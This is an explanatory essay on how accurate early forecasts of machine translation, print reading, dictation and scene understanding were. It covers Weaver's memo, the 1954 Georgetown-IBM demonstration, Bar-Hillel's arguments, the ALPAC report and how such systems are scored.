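# Early forecasts of when machines would read, translate, take dictation and understand scenes, and how accurate they were

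## The four tasks and what makes a forecast about them right or wrong

From the late 1940s to the 1970s, researchers, funding agencies and expert panels estimated how soon machines would have four ordinary human skills: reading a printed page, translating a text, typing from dictation and saying what is in a room. Machines reached some of these targets decades later than forecast, but they also eventually did things that well-informed people had declared out of reach.

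We can't measure how far a forecast missed without knowing what it predicted. "A machine that reads" could mean one that sorts cheques printed in one special font, or one that can read a doctor's handwriting. Each of the four tasks covers a range like this.

### Easy and hard forms of each task

Optical character recognition (OCR) turns an image of printed or handwritten text into machine-readable characters. The task is easiest when every page uses the same font, because the program only has to distinguish a few dozen shapes that hardly vary. Omnifont reading is harder because the program has to handle ordinary print in any typeface, along with smudges and odd column layouts. Free handwriting is harder still because letters run into one another, and a program often cannot find where one letter ends until it has partly identified the word.

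Machine translation (MT) is the use of computers to translate text from one human language to another. The least ambitious systems translate word for word, like an automatic dictionary, and leave the reader to make sentences out of the results. More ambitious systems produce a draft that a human editor corrects. The most ambitious goal is fully automatic high-quality translation (FAHQT). This is Bar-Hillel's term, and in *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (1960) he used it to mean translation as good as an experienced human translator's, with nobody editing the result.

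Early speech researchers hoped for a "speech typewriter", a machine that types what anyone dictates in ordinary speech. The easy form of the task is recognizing the ten digits, spoken one at a time by one person whose voice the machine has been adjusted to. Free dictation is harder because the vocabulary runs to tens of thousands of words, speakers don't pause between words, and the next speaker may have a different accent or a cold.

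Scene understanding means naming the objects in a picture of a real place and saying how they are arranged. Early vision researchers often worked instead with a blocks world of plain geometric solids on a bare background, where a line in the image nearly always marks the edge of a block. In a furnished room, lines also come from shadows, wallpaper and wood grain. Tables block chairs from view, and there is no complete list of the objects that might appear.

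The single font, the ten digits and the blocks make their tasks easier by narrowing the material, while the translation aid does so by leaving part of the job to a person. Martínez-Plumed, Caballero and colleagues (2022) encountered this difference in *AI Watch*, when they graded AI technologies for the European Commission. They wanted scales on which each level covers everything below it and more. This worked fairly well for speech, where the levels run from limited voice commands to native-level recognition in any conditions. For translation they kept an older scale, which runs from computer-assisted human translation to fully automatic high-quality translation (FAHQT) on any subject, and they acknowledged that its lower levels differ mainly in how much the machine does alone. A forecast of "useful machine translation soon" can therefore prove right either because the machine improved or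 because a human editor still did part of the work.

### Demonstration, prototype, product, parity

The second source of confusion is which stage of development a forecast refers to. The table roughly matches the four stages that matter for these tasks with the Technology Readiness Levels, a nine-step scale that NASA introduced and the European Commission adapted.

| Stage | Where the system works | Who supplies the material | Readiness level |
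|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | A laboratory | The builders | Up to 4 |
| Working prototype | Realistic conditions or a live trial | Likely users, with the builders close by | 5 to 7 |
| Product in common use | Everyday work | Whoever has the product | 8 to 9, plus wide adoption |
| Human parity | A stated test | Whoever sets the test | Not on the scale |

A demonstration proves that a machine can do something at least once under conditions its builders chose. They choose the speaker, the vocabulary and the sentences, so an onlooker learns nothing about the sentences they left out. Success on the easy form of a task isn't necessarily an early version of success on the hard form. *RAIL* (Vasquez, Terven and Garay-Jiménez, 2026), a method for assigning readiness levels to AI projects from written descriptions, sensibly gives a project whose evidence is narrower than its claim only the level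 that the evidence supports for the broad claim. Under this rule, a machine that recognises its inventor's spoken digits without error may rank high as a digit recogniser and near the bottom as a speech typewriter.

A technology's level depends heavily on the form of the task. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues put translation by a human with computer help at level 9, the top, and fully automatic high-quality translation (FAHQT) on unrestricted subjects at level 1. Their ratings describe the early 2020s and are now dated, but a gap of eight levels within one technology at one date suggests how much the meaning of a forecast about "machine translation" can vary if it doesn't specify the task.

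A system can reach level 9 without being in common use. Level 9 requires a system that works in real operation, and Martínez-Plumed and colleagues expressly left costs and social acceptance out of their assessment. For example, Tanner, Muñoz and Ros (2009), in *Measuring Mass Text Digitization Quality and Usefulness*, mention an IBM page reader that processed typed earnings reports for the US Social Security Administration. It cost over three million dollars, so almost nobody else could have afforded one.

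Human parity, the claim that a system matches human performance on a stated test, is separate from the other three stages. A product can sell widely while doing much worse than a person, as rough translation does when a reader wants only the gist. A laboratory system can also match people on one set of recordings and never become a product. Whether a system has reached parity depends on which people it is compared with and which test is used. When Bar-Hillel wrote of "100%" quality, he meant the work of an average qualified translator, who sometimes makes mistakes, and he compared only averages. A critic who asks a machine to match the best living literary translator, or never to make a mistake, is using a different standard.

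### What a forecast contains, and how it can fail

To be scored later, a forecast needs a target definition, which states what the system must do, on what material and how well. Without one, the same machine can count as both a success and a failure. Pierce (1965), reporting for a committee that reviewed the field, took machine translation to mean getting useful text in another language "without recourse to human translation or editing". He wrote that nobody had yet achieved this for general scientific text. A later National Academies report on translation from Japanese to English defined the same term as translation by a computer "with or without human intervention". A system whose every page goes through a human editor is therefore machine translation by the second definition but not by Pierce's.

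The date is the part of a forecast that people remember. A forecast of "within ten years" is wrong if ten years pass and no machine can do the task. A forecast of "never" can be refuted by a single success, but no amount of waiting can prove it. If someone forecast "never" in 1960 and no machine had succeeded by 1990, thirty years of failed attempts were some evidence for the forecast, but it could not yet be counted as correct.

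Most forecasts also rest on conditions, stated or not. The usual condition is funding. If a sponsor closes a programme in its third year, a forecast that assumed ten years of funding no longer applies, and it would be unfair to count it as simply wrong. Other conditions are technical. Bar-Hillel thought that commercial translation centres, where machines and human editors shared the work, had a serious chance within a few years, provided among other things that somebody built a reliable print reader and that a sizeable group prepared the dictionaries. One of his forecasts about translation therefore depended on progress in OCR. A condition should count in a forecast's favour only if the forecaster named it in advance, because anyone can find a missing condition afterwards.

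A forecast with a clear target can be wrong in its date, in the order of difficulty it implies, or in the reason it gives.

A forecast can be wrong about the dates but right about the order in which the tasks are achieved, or the reverse. Suppose a forecaster in 1960 gives omnifont reading five years, free dictation ten and FAHQT fifteen, and the real waits turn out to be twenty, forty and sixty. Each wait is four times as long as forecast, but the order is right. This forecaster understood which tasks were harder and misjudged the pace of the whole field. Another might get one date nearly right but put the tasks in the wrong order, which suggests a poor grasp of what makes them hard. Comparing the order is only fair when the versions of the tasks are similarly ambitious. For example, the fact that spoken-digit recognition arrived before FAHQT is very little evidence about whether speech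 recognition is easier than translation.

Errors in a forecast's reasoning are the hardest to spot, because a correct date hides them. Suppose an expert predicts the right year for machine dictation but says it must wait until linguists have written down the rules of spoken English. The machine that arrives that year uses statistical rules that a program estimated from many recordings, and the linguists' rulebook is still unfinished. The expert was right about the date but wrong about what made the task hard, and the same theory would be a poor guide to the next task. A forecaster can also identify a real obstacle but get the date wrong, only because they assumed that nobody would find a way past it.

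### Scores, and why a good one can mislead

"How well" usually comes down to a number. For speech the standard number is word error rate. A scorer lines up the machine's transcript with a correct one, the reference, and counts the words that the machine substituted (S), deleted (D) or inserted (I). Dividing by the number of words actually spoken (N) gives

word error rate = (S + D + I) / N.

Zero is perfect. The rate can pass 100%, since a machine may insert any number of words that nobody said.

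Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SMART*, give an example from a recorded talk. The speaker said twelve words: "There are no new memories added; you have not changed the story." One commercial recogniser dropped only "not", so S = 0, D = 1 and I = 0, and its error rate is 1/12, or 8.33%. A second recogniser kept all twelve words but added "Uh, well" at the start, which left the meaning unchanged. Those two insertions give it an error rate of 2/12, or 16.67%, twice that of the transcript that reversed the speaker's meaning.

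Such accidents do not always cancel out over many hours of speech. Across the recordings that Gu and colleagues tested, the recogniser with the lower overall error rate (9.64% against 11.13%) made slightly more errors that changed the meaning (3.60% against 3.42%). This reversal is suggestive at best, because the second gap is small and a language model judged whether the meaning had changed. *Evaluation of Automatic Speech Recognition Using Generative Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which the ranking of recognisers also changed with the choice of measure.

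Medicine supplies firmer evidence. In *WER is Unaware* (2025), Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues gave two clinicians 298 pairs of sentences, each showing what a patient said and what a recogniser wrote. The clinicians marked whether the difference would have changed their understanding of the patient's condition and, if so, whether the change mattered much. Word error rate tracked their ratings poorly. Turning "there is some extra bleeding" into "there isn't some extra bleeding" changes one word, which adds only a tenth of a percentage point to the error rate in a consultation of a thousand words. The clinicians themselves agreed on only 79% of the pairs before they met to resolve their differences, mostly because they drew the line between no impact and minimal impact in different places. That disagreement must explain some of the poor fit, but it can hardly explain errors such as a lost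 negation.

Word error rate at least compares the machine's output with a fixed answer, because a recording has more or less one correct transcript. A sentence has many good translations and a room has many good descriptions, so a forecaster who wants a number for those tasks has to say who will judge the output, or which objects and relations the machine must name.

OCR looks like the simplest case, but its accuracy percentages still make it seem better than it is. A machine that gets 99% of characters right leaves 25 errors on a page of 2,500 characters. A five-letter word is correct only if all five letters are right, and if errors fall independently, the chance of that is 0.99⁵, or about 0.951. So roughly one five-letter word in twenty is wrong, or about one every other line.

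Character errors cluster where the ink has faded or the paper has creased. They therefore spoil fewer words than independent errors would, because five errors inside one word spoil only that word. Tanner and colleagues work out the limits for a page of 1,000 words and 5,000 characters at 90% character accuracy. The 500 wrong characters could spoil as few as 100 words or as many as 500. They also measured the British Library's online archive of nineteenth-century newspapers, where OCR had got 83.6% of the characters right. Independent errors at that rate would leave only about 41% of five-letter words intact, but 78% of all words were intact, so errors in old newspapers are strongly clustered.

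Accuracy was lower for the words that people type into a search box. It fell to 68.4% when words such as "the" and "it" were left out, and to 63.4% for significant words with a capital letter, mostly names of people and places. Tanner and colleagues had sampled some of the clearest patches on each page, so accuracy across the whole archive was probably lower still.

Whether a given score is good enough therefore depends on the job. A newspaper usually repeats an important name several times, and a search engine needs to find it only once. Tanner and colleagues estimate that with 90% word accuracy, most search engines that tolerate misspellings would find more than 98% of what a user looks for. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues consider 98% or 99% character accuracy sufficient for most OCR applications. The same 25 errors a page would have been a serious problem for a 1960 translation program,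 since Bar-Hillel describes the machines of his day as "totally unable to deal with misprints".

A translation system with a high score can also mislead its readers, a danger Bar-Hillel saw early. Some groups that had given up on perfection proposed to settle for smooth text that was correct "95%" of the time, a trade slogan he did not take literally. Readers can often spot a misread letter, since "tbe" is not an English word, but they have few cues that a sentence in good grammatical English is mistranslated, and they may be unable to check it against the original. Bar-Hillel preferred rough output that offered an editor several renderings to choose from, though it would have looked worse in a demonstration.

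## Translation: from the code-breaking idea to the ALPAC report, 1947 to 1971

Bar-Hillel's warning about smooth output followed a decade of high hopes for machine translation. Those hopes began in March 1947, when Warren Weaver, a mathematician who handled science grants at the Rockefeller Foundation, wrote to ask Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), whether a computer could translate. Weaver had guessed that wartime code-breakers could solve messages without knowing what language they were in. He suggested treating a Russian article as English that somebody had "coded in some strange symbols". He thought a machine would be worth having even if it translated only scientific papers, and into clumsy English.

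In their letters, Weaver and Wiener (1947) disagreed about what made mechanical translation difficult. Wiener thought the boundaries between words were too vague, and their emotional associations too wide, for any mechanical scheme to be promising. He pointed out that even Basic English, a simplified English, keeps its vocabulary very small by using words such as "get" in many senses. Weaver replied that 2,000 words give only 4 million two-word combinations, so a computer could store "get up" and "get over" as if they were single words. This dealt with storage but not with Wiener's worry about meaning, since a person can get over a fence or an illness, and another language may need a different verb for each. Wiener's one exception to his pessimism was machines that read print to the blind, which he thought were nearer than machine translation.

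Two years later, Weaver (1949) set out the idea at greater length in *Translation*, a memorandum sent to about 200 acquaintances. He told a story from the war in which a mathematician wrote about 100 words in Turkish, replaced the special Turkish letters with plain ones and turned the result into a column of five-digit numbers. By the next day, a colleague who did not know Turkish, or even that the message was in Turkish, had recovered the text. Weaver supposed that the colleague had used the frequencies and patterns of letters, and that all languages share such statistical properties.

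The story supports the idea less well than Weaver thought. The colleague recovered the Turkish text but thought he had failed, because it meant nothing to him. He had undone a cipher, which turns letters into numbers by a fixed rule. A translator starts where he stopped, with the Turkish text, and no fixed rule pairs its words with English ones.

One of Weaver's suggestions besides cryptography dealt with words that have several meanings, such as "fast", which can mean rapid or motionless. Someone who reads a page through a slit one word wide cannot tell which is meant. If the slit widens to show N words on each side, the meaning becomes clear once N is large enough. Weaver asked how small N could be and still give the right meaning in a tolerable share of cases. He saw that nobody could list every phrase. Even with the 2,000 words of his letter to Wiener, there are 8 billion possible three-word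 phrases and about 3 × 10¹⁶ five-word phrases. A program would therefore need some method of using the neighbouring words, which he left to others to find.

He also cited a 1943 theorem by Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts about what a machine with feedback loops can deduce. He took it to show that translation was solvable in principle, to the extent that language is logical. The approach he liked best was to look for the structure that all languages share. He compared speakers of different languages to people shouting to one another from tall towers, who could talk easily if they went down to a common basement.

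In his memorandum, Weaver was careful about the quality he forecast and gave no dates. He thought "perfect" translation was almost surely unattainable, but that translation with some stated percentage of errors was almost surely attainable. He expected little from machines in literature and more in technical writing, where words have fewer meanings. Nobody could score this forecast without first choosing an error percentage and a set of texts. Researchers revived his decoding idea decades later in statistical translation.

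In 1951 MIT appointed Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an Israeli philosopher and logician, mainly to survey the prospects for machine translation. He concluded in that survey that highly accurate, fully automatic translation was not achievable in the near future, and that a person would have to work with the machine where accuracy mattered. His pessimism in 1960 therefore dated back to this survey, although the argument he gave for it was new.

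Bar-Hillel estimated that when the first conference on machine translation met at MIT in June 1952, work on the subject worldwide amounted to about three full-time workers and $10,000 a year. For 1958 he estimated 200 to 250 workers and $3 million, and much of that growth followed a single public demonstration.

### The demonstration of January 1954

Léon Dostert had organised the simultaneous interpreting at the Nuremberg trials and now ran Georgetown University's language institute. He went to the 1952 conference as a sceptic and left convinced that the field needed an experiment more than theory. He persuaded IBM to join him. On 7 January 1954, at IBM's headquarters in New York, an operator who knew no Russian fed Russian sentences on punched cards into an IBM 701 computer, which printed them in English. IBM said there were more than sixty sentences.

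In *The first public demonstration of machine translation*, Hutchins reconstructed the system from accounts by its linguist, Paul Garvin, and its programmer, Peter Sheridan. The dictionary had 250 entries, including whole words, stems and endings, each with at most two English equivalents. The program used six rules to choose between equivalents, leave words out or change their order. Dostert and Garvin selected the sentences carefully, and the dictionary contained only the words needed for them. Most of the sentences came from organic chemistry and followed a few patterns, such as "Starch is produced by mechanical methods from potatoes." Reporters preferred the handful on general subjects, such as "We transmit thoughts by means of speech." The selection included no negatives, questions or sentences with more than one clause. It also largely avoided "a" and "the", which a program must supply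 because Russian lacks them.

One of the reporters' favourite sentences was "Magnitude of angle is determined by the relation of length of arc to radius". The program handled the second word of the Russian original, *ugla* ("of angle"), as follows.

1. It split the word into a stem, *ugl-*, and an ending, *-a*, because the dictionary listed them separately.
2. The entry for *ugl-* offered "coal" and "angle". It carried the code 121, an instruction to look in the next entry for either 221, meaning "take the first equivalent", or 222, meaning "take the second".
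3. The ending *-a* carried 222, so the program took "angle".
4. The program then translated the ending itself, which offered either "of" or nothing. Its code, 131, was an instruction to look for the code 23 in the entry before. The program did not find it, so it took "of" and moved it in front of the noun, which gave "of angle".

*Newsweek* said that rules of context and syntax had let the machine tell "angle" from "coal". Hutchins points out that the Russian isn't really ambiguous, because these are two separate words and the forms in question, *ugla* for "angle" and *uglya* for "coal", are spelled differently. Garvin created the ambiguity by splitting off the endings, and his rule then resolved it.

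The verb *yavlyayetsya* shows the method's limits better because it is truly ambiguous. It can mean "appears" or "constitutes", among other things, and the program chose a translation using a code on the word before it. "Vladimir" carried the code for "appears", so the machine wrote that Vladimir "appears for work late in the morning". "Law" carried the code for "constitutes". In a sentence about the science of oxygen compounds, the program used the code on "compounds", although the subject of the verb is "science". The method would have failed on a sentence saying that Vladimir was an important factor in something, because his code would have produced "appears" instead of "constitutes".

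Dostert told the press that "five, perhaps three, years hence" computers might well convert meaning between several languages in important fields. He estimated that 100 rules would be enough to govern 20,000 words. *Chemical & Engineering News* (1954) reported his figure as up to a hundred rules for scientific and technical literature in general. Cuthbert Hurd of IBM promised a special translating machine in three to five years. Some newspapers went further. The *Christian Science Monitor* reported that electronic brains were expected to be translating all languages within a few years, and a writer for the *New York Herald Tribune* thought the machine would eventually identify the right meaning of "apron" in a sentence about a pilot taxiing her plane on one.

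Dostert compared the experiment to the Wright brothers' flight at Kitty Hawk and cautioned that nobody could yet put a Russian book in at one end and take an English book out at the other. A week later, an editorial in the *Christian Science Monitor* also urged caution, reminding readers that a language has several hundred thousand words.

In proposing a hundred rules for 20,000 words, Dostert assumed that each rule would cover 200 words, nearly five times the ratio in the experiment, where six rules covered 250 entries, or about 42 each. The experiment could not test that assumption. Most of the system's information was in the codes on the dictionary entries, and these depended on which words were adjacent in some sixty sentences. A dictionary of 250 entries allows 62,500 ordered pairs of neighbours, and one of 20,000 allows 400 million. Most of those pairs never occur, but nobody in 1954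 knew how many of the rest would need a code that clashed with an existing one.

In the demonstration, Sheridan showed that a commercial computer could look up words, apply rules to them and print a readable sentence. Earlier work had stayed on paper or used punched cards. To support Dostert's forecast, however, the machine would have had to translate sentences that its builders had not seen. In 1967 Garvin admitted that the program was severely restricted, but he maintained that it could translate any sentence that met its narrow specifications, once somebody had added the words. Hutchins accepts this for chemistry sentences built on the same patterns, but he thinks the codes for the general sentences worked only for that day's demonstration.

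The Georgetown researchers' own conduct supports him, since they examined the 1954 coding for a few months and then abandoned it. By January 1957 they had split into four groups with different methods. The demonstration did win funding. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), acting through the National Science Foundation, gave Georgetown some $400,000 over three years and later nearly $1.5 million. News of the demonstration also stimulated work in the Soviet Union, where 347 people from 79 institutions attended a conference on machine translation in 1958. When the five years that Dostert had allowed ran out in January 1959, no system did what he had described.

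### "The box was in the pen"

One Georgetown group, under Ariadne Lukjanow, nevertheless claimed that fully automatic high-quality translation (FAHQT) of Russian chemistry was close. Its method sorted the Russian words in its texts into some 300 classes of meaning. Bar-Hillel, who toured most of the American research centres in the autumn of 1958, did not believe the claim. He wrote that if the group published its program in full, anyone who took the trouble could find within a week a sentence in a chemical text that the program would get wrong or leave ambiguous. He based his confidence on an argument in an appendix to his survey.

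In *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, Bar-Hillel (1960) gave the example "The box was in the pen," from a story in which Little John finds the toy box he was looking for. Suppose that "pen" has only two meanings in English, a writing instrument and an enclosure where small children play, and that the target language has a different word for each. Anyone who knows English will think of the playpen at once. Bar-Hillel claimed that no existing or imaginable program would enable a computer to do the same.

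The reader relies on knowing roughly how big things are, because both meanings of "pen" are nouns that fit the sentence grammatically. A toy box is smaller than a playpen and far larger than a writing pen, so it can ordinarily be inside only the playpen. No dictionary or translation program of the time contained such facts.

Weaver would have answered that the machine should look at more of the surrounding words. Bar-Hillel replied that Weaver had assumed that what was true of readers was also true of machines. An intelligent reader with the whole book can tell what its middle word means, but does so with the help of prior knowledge. He gave an example in which neighbouring words are not enough. In "The pen was in the inkstand" the pen is for writing, and in "The inkstand was in the pen" it is presumably an enclosure. Both sentences consist of the same words, so a method that only notes which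 words occur nearby must treat them alike and get one wrong.

His colleagues usually objected that someone could give the machine the missing knowledge. Bar-Hillel answered that the machine would then need a universal encyclopedia as well as a dictionary, and he called this "utterly chimerical". He argued that the number of facts people know is in a sense infinite. Someone who knows that a room has exactly eight chairs also knows that it has more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on without end. People infer such facts when they need them. He allowed that a machine might make the same inferences, but nobody had seriously proposed a way to get it to do so when a person would.

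The problem in Bar-Hillel's example affects many other sentences. A programmer could add a fact about boxes and pens, but a critic could then write a sentence about a piano and a cupboard, and another about a whale and a bucket. Each needs a different fact, so adding facts one at a time would never cover them all. Bar-Hillel had good reason to conclude that no program of his day could correctly translate a large class of sentences, and that nobody knew how to write one that could.

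He claimed more than this, though not consistently. In the appendix he ruled out FAHQT for the "foreseeable future", but in the body of the survey he described the same argument as almost a full demonstration that it was unattainable "altogether". His own example of the chairs shows why the argument does not support the stronger claim. The infinitely many facts about how many chairs there are not can all be derived from the number eight and a few rules of arithmetic. An infinity of facts therefore rules out a machine that stores them one by one, but not one that stores some and works out the rest. Nobody in 1960 knew how to build such a machine, and this remaining objection was a good reason to expect a long wait.

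Bar-Hillel also assumed that people would have to supply the knowledge deliberately, as they write an encyclopedia. He did not consider that a program might learn the usual sizes of boxes and pens from large amounts of ordinary text, which is roughly how today's translation systems learn such facts. Yet he came close to the idea elsewhere in the survey, where he wrote that machines that could not learn, "in a sophisticated sense of this word", would never consistently produce high-quality translations. This is hard to reconcile with his claim that no imaginable program could choose the right meaning of "pen", unless he thought such learning was impossible, and he did not argue for that.

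Bar-Hillel's standard of quality, the work of an average qualified translator, raises a further difficulty. A machine could mistranslate every sentence like the one about the pen and still meet that standard, provided such sentences were rare and it made fewer mistakes than the translator elsewhere. His argument therefore depends on how often they occur, and he admitted that he had no idea. He was ready to believe that a whole scientific article might contain none. He replied that a human editor must check the output as long as such sentences occur at all. That would follow if the standard were perfection, which he had explicitly rejected.

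Bar-Hillel's estimates of ordinary ambiguity were better evidence for the short-term forecast. A Russian scientific sentence of twenty words might have a few tens of thousands of possible renderings if a program simply combines the dictionary meanings. If the program settles all but four of the words and leaves three choices for each of those, the number falls to 3⁴ = 81, and the builders feel that they have nearly finished. But four of the twenty words still have no settled meaning, and Bar-Hillel estimated that the best methods of 1960 left at least five or six. He quoted a name for this mistake, the "80% fallacy". The last 20% takes many times the effort of the first 80%, and he expected a few percent to resist every effort.

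### What Bar-Hillel expected soon, and his case against statistics

He advised against waiting for full automation and recommended finding the best way to divide the work between a machine and a human editor. His forecast about commercial translation centres assumed this arrangement. He wanted experiments to determine which tasks each should do. Some tasks that are easy for people are hard for programs. For example, a typist who barely knows Russian can mark which dots end sentences and which belong to abbreviations, but a program that gets this wrong misreads everything that follows.

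The print reader was one of his conditions because typing was expensive. Putting a Russian text on punched cards cost about half a cent a word, and by one estimate a machine might read print for a tenth of that. Human translation from Russian cost one to three cents a word, so the saving would be 15% to 45% of the price the centres had to beat. Bar-Hillel was scornful of Erwin Reifler of the University of Washington, who had predicted in August 1957 that a device able to take in a whole page at a glance was about two years away. The best estimates he knew of in 1959 put a reliable and versatile reader another five years away.

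Bar-Hillel was just as sceptical about statistics. He recalled that seven or eight years earlier, many people had expected the statistical theory of communication to solve most problems of language, and research groups were still counting words without showing how the counts would improve a translation. He also criticised groups such as the one at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, for their "empirical approach" of distrusting existing grammar books and deriving new rules from a collection of texts. He thought this was wasteful because grammarians had already drawn on far more Russian than any such collection contained.

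Above all, he did not want a machine to choose a meaning merely because it was the most common one. In a chemical paper, a given Russian word nearly always has the same English equivalent. A program that always uses that equivalent will be right so often that nobody expects an exception. When one occurs, the program produces the kind of smooth mistranslation he had warned about.

The danger he described was real regardless of the computers of his day, but his objection to deriving rules from texts depended on their limits. He compared the work of generations of grammarians with the small samples that a research group in 1960 could put on punched cards, and that comparison would change if computers could take in more text than any grammarian could read. He presented the objection as advice on method and did not suggest that it might stop applying.

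### The ALPAC committee

By the mid-1960s American agencies had spent about $20 million over ten years on machine translation and closely related subjects. The three main sponsors were the Department of Defense, the CIA and the National Science Foundation. The National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) in April 1964 at their request. Its chairman, John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories, defined machine translation as translation without any human editing. Its members included Anthony Oettinger of Harvard and David Hays of RAND, whose institutions both had research groups in the field.

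In *Language and Machines* (1966), the ALPAC committee recognised two possible reasons for funding machine translation research. The work might be good science, or it might soon make translation cheaper or better, or meet a need. Most of the funding had plainly rested on the practical reason, so the committee examined translation as a whole and asked whether machines would improve it.

ALPAC found no shortage of translators. The Joint Publications Research Service, a government translation office, had about 4,000 translators under contract and used some 300 of them in an average month. The employment service in Washington had roughly 500 translators registered and no requests for a full-time one. About three-quarters of the papers listed in *Physics Abstracts* were in English. The committee suggested that scientists who needed a lot of Russian learn to read it, which took 200 hours or less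 for papers in their own field.

As evidence of translation quality, ALPAC cited a reading test by the American Institutes for Research. Readers answered questions on Russian scientific papers in three versions: a human translation, the unedited output of the Air Force's system, and the same output corrected by a human editor. The table shows how much worse readers did with the machine versions than with the human translation.

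| Subject and version | Accuracy | Reading speed | Comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics, unedited | 10% lower | 21% slower | 29% lower |
| Physics, edited | 3% lower | 11% slower | 13% lower |
| Earth sciences, unedited | 16% lower | 21% slower | 25% lower |
| Earth sciences, edited | 5% lower | 11% slower | 23% lower |

Readers could evidently learn a good deal from the raw output. The poor result for edited text is more damaging, because the agencies were paying editors to make it as good as a human translation.

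The committee also printed four systems' translations of passages from one Russian article on space biology. One version rendered guinea pigs as "maritime piglets". The Air Force's system gave "onion/bow" for a plant in a list of vegetables, and turned the cells of different tissues into "cages of different fabrics". A word list for biology, or checking the neighbouring words as Weaver had proposed, would correct most of these mistakes without the reasoning about sizes that Bar-Hillel's famous example required. Bar-Hillel had identified a real obstacle, but the systems of the 1960s were failing on much simpler problems.

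Bar-Hillel had expected a partly mechanised centre that could compete with human translators on price to appear within a few years. The Air Force's centre, at Wright-Patterson Air Force Base in Ohio, began full operation in February 1964 and produced about 100,000 words of edited translation a day, but it was cheaper than only some human translators. ALPAC found that it spent about $36 per 1,000 Russian words, against $40 for the Air Force's own staff translators and $33 for outside contractors. The Joint Publications Research Service charged $16 per 1,000 English words, or roughly $21.60 per 1,000 Russian words, since a Russian text grows by about 35% in English. Expert readers judged the Service's translations better than the centre's. The centre took 109 days over an average document, while the Service promised 50 pages in 15 days.

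Bar-Hillel's forecast was conditional on a print reader, which the centre lacked, but having one would not have made the forecast accurate. Typing and other input cost $4.10 per 1,000 words, close to the half cent a word he had assumed, but this was only 11% of the total. Editing accounted for 31%, and assembling the finished pages with their figures and equations accounted for 40%. A free print reader would have lowered the price only to about $32 per 1,000 words.

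The committee liked more modest uses of computers. At a German military translation agency in Mannheim, people translated and a computer looked up terms, the reverse of the arrangement in Ohio. Translators underlined the terms they wanted help with, and the computer printed a glossary for that text. In a small experiment, translators with ordinary dictionaries took on average 66% longer than those with the glossary, and the glossary users made a third fewer errors.

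ALPAC concluded that there was "no immediate or predictable prospect" of useful machine translation. In 1962, after eight years of work, the Georgetown group still needed editors to make its output useful, and the edited translations took slightly longer and cost more than ordinary translation. ALPAC's conclusion was a short-range forecast. The committee thought a sudden success very unlikely but did not rule it out. It also printed the view of Victor Yngve, who led the MIT group and was convinced that fully automatic translation would one day be feasible, but thought it "anybody's guess" how soon anyone would acquire the necessary knowledge.

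### What followed the report

The committee wanted agencies to support computational linguistics as a science, without expecting better translation from it soon, and to spend money separately on practical improvements such as glossaries and tests of quality. Some people feared that the sponsors would hear only the negative half of the report, so Pierce added a statement asking for $2.5 to $3 million a year for computational linguistics at four or five centres. He wanted large-scale work because small experiments and miniature models of language had "proved seriously deceptive in the past", which fits what happened after 1954.

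The fear was reasonable because, according to Hutchins (1996), most of the funded research on computers and language at the time aimed at full-scale machine translation, so a cut to translation was bound to hurt the wider field. Nelson (1967), who covered the report for *Science*, found only a few American institutions with translation projects, among them the University of Texas, Georgetown and the CIA. He also wrote that enthusiasm had already faded, which suggests that the committee sped up a decline that had already begun. Pangeanic, a translation company, considers the report's impact somewhat exaggerated, because work continued at Wayne State University and elsewhere.

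The committee printed eleven of the Georgetown-IBM sentences from the 1954 demonstration beside the garbled space biology and remarked that the earlier samples were more readable. Hutchins objects that this treated a showcase designed for a small range of sentences as a standard for judging later systems. He has a point, because a reader who compared the samples would think that ten years of research had made translation worse. But the committee did say that the early text was "simple, or selected", and it called the early results deceptively encouraging. Its main evidence, the reading test and the accounts of the Air Force's centre, did not involve the 1954 sentences.

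ALPAC's finding on demand is easier to criticise. The committee counted translators into English for American readers, and acknowledged that these readers needed translation less than scientists with any other native language. The European Coal and Steel Community, whose computerised glossaries the committee admired, had to work in four official languages. The committee also measured what people asked for when a translation cost money and took weeks. It dismissed the long queue for one free translation programme, arguing that people always want more of anything free. The finding was sensible advice for a budget in 1966, but it gave little idea of what readers would do if translation became instant and nearly free.

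None of this affects the forecast that useful translation without human help was not in sight. The forecast was correct for a sponsor who wanted to know whether to expect such a system within five years.

In 1971 investigators examined whether fully automatic high-quality translation (FAHQT) was feasible at all, a question ALPAC had left open. Full automation was easy to define, but they doubted that anyone could define high quality in absolute terms, and they turned to Bar-Hillel's comparison with the average human translator. By that standard, judging feasibility partly means giving a fair sample of texts to both people and machines and comparing their mistakes, including those in sentences like the one about the pen.

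## Reading machines: why print was judged the nearest task, 1950 to 1976

The translation centres that Bar-Hillel hoped for needed a machine that could read print, and he and others expected one well before good translation. They had good reasons. An English page uses 26 letters in upper and lower case, ten digits and some punctuation, whereas a translation program needs a dictionary of many thousands of words. A page is also flat, so letters don't hide one another as objects in a scene do. And each character seems to have one correct reading, which any clerk can check.

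Offices also wanted reading machines, because they fed their computers with punched cards and somebody had to type every card. According to Halacy's popular book *Computers* (1962), Americans wrote 14 billion cheques in 1961. In *Automatic Character Recognition* (1961), a National Bureau of Standards survey of reading machines, Mary Elizabeth Stevens cited a count of 46 kinds of US government paperwork that together produced more than two million forms a day. Georgetown's translation project had already typed about a million words of text and expected to type three million more in its first year of regular work. P. M. Pahl, who studied what translation programs needed from a reading machine, put typing at roughly 60% of their cost per word. ALPAC later found a much smaller share at the Air Force's centre.

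### Machines that read one font

In 1929 an inventor named Tauschek applied for a patent on a machine that would "replace reading by a person", but commercial reading machines arrived only after computers had created a demand for them. The first optical reader in everyday production went to *Reader's Digest* in 1955. Its maker, Intelligent Machines Research, became part of Farrington, which had installed more than 40 machines by 1961.

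An optical reader moves the paper past a sensor, finds the line of print and turns each character into a pattern of light and dark cells. The simplest way to identify the character is template matching, in which the machine compares this pattern with its stored patterns, one for each character it can recognize, and chooses the best match.

Matching characters against stored templates only works if the print hardly varies. Suppose a machine uses a grid five cells wide and seven high, and stores the letter I as seven dark cells down the middle column. If the printed I sits one column to the right, seven cells that should be dark are light and seven that should be light are dark. Only 21 of the 35 cells match the template, while 28 would match if the space were blank. The machine therefore has to line up each character before comparing it, and it needs a new set of templates for each typeface.

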